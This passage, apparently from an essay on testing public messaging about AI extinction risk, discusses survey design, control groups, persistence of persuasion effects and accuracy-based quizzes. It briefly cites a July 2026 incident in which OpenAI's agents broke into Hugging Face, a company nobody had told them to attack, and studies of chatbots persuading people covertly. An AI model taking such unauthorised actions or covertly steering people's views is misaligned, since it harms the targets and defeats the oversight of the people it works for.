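Online tests can be cheap. Wilson paid $125.71 to recruit 80 people to read a text that took about three minutes. At that price, two groups of 930 would cost about $2,900 and two groups of 5,800 about $18,000, not counting any follow-up. A speaker with 60 people in a library can't recruit more this way. With 30 people in each group, she could reliably detect a difference of about 7 points if she asked everyone twice and compared the changes, or 18 points if she asked only once. If she finds no difference, the talk may still have had an effect too small for her to detect reliably.

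### Before and after a talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports estimates from 89 people who attended a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would destroy or disempower humanity was 50% before the talk and 70% after it. The abstract gives the 70% figure first, which on its own could suggest that one evening had convinced an ordinary audience, but the talk could have caused only the increase from 50%.

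Even the change in the median is misleading. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers counted each range as its midpoint, so the median could only move in jumps, in this case from 50% (the "40–60%" range) to 70% (the "60–80%" range). The average rose by only about 6 points. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 chose the same range again. A fair summary would give all of these figures, not just the 70%.

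The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the high starting point. Only half of the roughly 180 people there answered both surveys. Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among people who had heard only a little about the subject and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. A general audience would include more newcomers, but newcomers who choose such an event may be unusually open to its message. The survey asked about earlier knowledge only after the talk, which may have changed how much people thought they had known.

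The survey had no control group, so it can't show how much of the 6-point rise came from the arguments. Some people may have felt pressure to give a higher answer after an hour in a room with the speaker, though the poll was anonymous. Others may have thought harder about the question the second time.

An organizer can get a control group without turning anyone away. She can shuffle cards of two colors and hand them out at the door, then ask people with blue cards to answer the questions before the talk and people with yellow cards to answer them afterwards. The blue group's answers show what the audience thought before the talk, and nobody answers twice. People may still answer to please the speaker, and people with yellow cards who leave early will be missing. The design also needs a large audience, because with a standard deviation of 25 points, it would take about 270 people in each group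 to detect a 6-point difference reliably.

Estimates fell in the first AI Impacts poll but rose at Harvard, even though the moderator there put counterarguments to the speaker. At Harvard, the speaker could reply. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which would be worth testing next.

### How long the effect lasts

Nobody seems to have published a study that followed people for months after warning them about extinction from AI. Neither the Existential Risk Observatory nor the Harvard researchers surveyed their participants again.

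On other questions about AI, the few results differ on how long effects last. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 workers, some of whom read expert commentary on what AI might do to society. Days later, those who had read about benefits were still more favorable toward the government's use of AI, and those who had read about risks were still less favorable. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment with an invented politician, no effect on policy views remained after about two months.

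Three studies of persuasion by AI measured how much of the original effect was left later:

- **Three weeks.** Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had people discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The difference between the groups fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations, which is 60% of the original effect.
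- **One month.** In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation remained.
- **Five to ten months.** Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that the effect of AI persuaders had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders, who included champion debaters, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

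These conversations were about other subjects, so they don't show exactly how much of the effect of a talk on AI risk will last. They suggest that an effect measured the same evening will be larger than the effect that remains a month later, probably by a factor of two or more. A follow-up needs a bigger sample, both because a smaller effect is harder to detect and because some participants will not reply to the second survey. If 40% of the effect remains, detecting it takes about six times as many people as detecting the original effect.

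The control group has to answer the follow-up too, because public opinion changes in the meantime. The Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, before showing them anything. About 7% mentioned AI in December 2022 and 12% in April 2023, according to its *AI X-risk in the News*. The figures are not perfectly comparable, because only the first included Dutch people, but ChatGPT had become famous in between. Someone who gave a talk in December and asked the audience again in April could easily have mistaken the effect of the news for the effect of the talk.

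A message can also do well in a test but achieve little outside it, because test participants are paid to read it. In Velez and colleagues' main experiment, a chatbot that openly argued about universal basic income changed people's views by 0.36 standard deviations in one conversation. When the chatbot instead slipped arguments into eight weeks of ordinary use, the change was 0.034 standard deviations, and 40% of that group never came across the subject. A leaflet that most people throw away unread will likewise have a much smaller effect on a town than on a test group.

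### Why accuracy is the better measure

Most of these tests counted a message as successful if people ended up more worried or more convinced of the danger. By that standard, the misleading story about an AI that "woke up and escaped from its lab" would probably beat the fair account of the Hugging Face break-in. An AI company could instead measure whether a message calms people down and find that "a company left a door open" works best, though that story is misleading too.

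Measuring average worry can also fail to detect a very good explanation. Suppose half of an audience is terrified and thinks most AI researchers expect extinction, while the other half isn't worried at all and thinks no serious researcher believes it possible. After an accurate talk, the first half may worry less and the second half more, so the average might not change even though nearly everyone has learned something.

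Audiences don't reliably notice false claims. In their contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. Asking an audience "Did you learn something tonight?" therefore won't show whether what they learned is true.

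An accurate message can still change minds. When Costello and colleagues told their AI to argue without facts or evidence, it became much less effective at reducing belief in conspiracy theories. Other changes, such as halving the length of its replies, made little difference. Researchers can also measure knowledge directly, as the randomized trials in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) did with 2,858 people.

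A test can check whether people know what has happened and what experts think, and whether their beliefs are consistent with each other, even though nobody can mark an estimate of the chance of extinction right or wrong.

| Question | Good answer | Mistakes it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What did OpenAI's agents do in July 2026: become conscious and escape for good, break into a company nobody had told them to attack, or only follow instructions? | Break into a company nobody had told them to attack | The first answer exaggerates the incident and the last plays it down |
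| In a survey of AI researchers published in 2024, what was the median chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction: 0.1%, 5% or 50%? | 5%, though some researchers gave much higher figures | Thinking that experts see almost no risk, or that most expect disaster |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2050? And by 2100? | Any two numbers, as long as the second is not lower | Probabilities that contradict each other |

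The third question becomes more useful alongside one about worry, because the two answers together show whether a person's worry fits her own estimate.

Campaigners may object that knowledge doesn't lead people to sign petitions, and the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues partly support this. Campaigners can count signatures too, but they should check that the people who signed understood the danger and what the petition would do, because a message that wins signatures by leaving people misinformed has failed as an explanation.

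The person who writes the questions can also rig the test, for instance by asking only about facts that make AI look dangerous. The best protection is to have someone who disagrees with the writer about AI risk check the questions before the test. At least one question should test whether people exaggerate the danger and at least one whether they underestimate it, and the results should show the two kinds of mistake separately.

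This kind of test works with small audiences. If 30% of the control group and 65% of the people who heard the talk choose the right answer to a question, about 30 people in each group are enough to detect the difference reliably. The speaker in the library could not detect a 1.3-point change in the estimated chance of extinction, but she could find out whether her audience understood what happened at Hugging Face.
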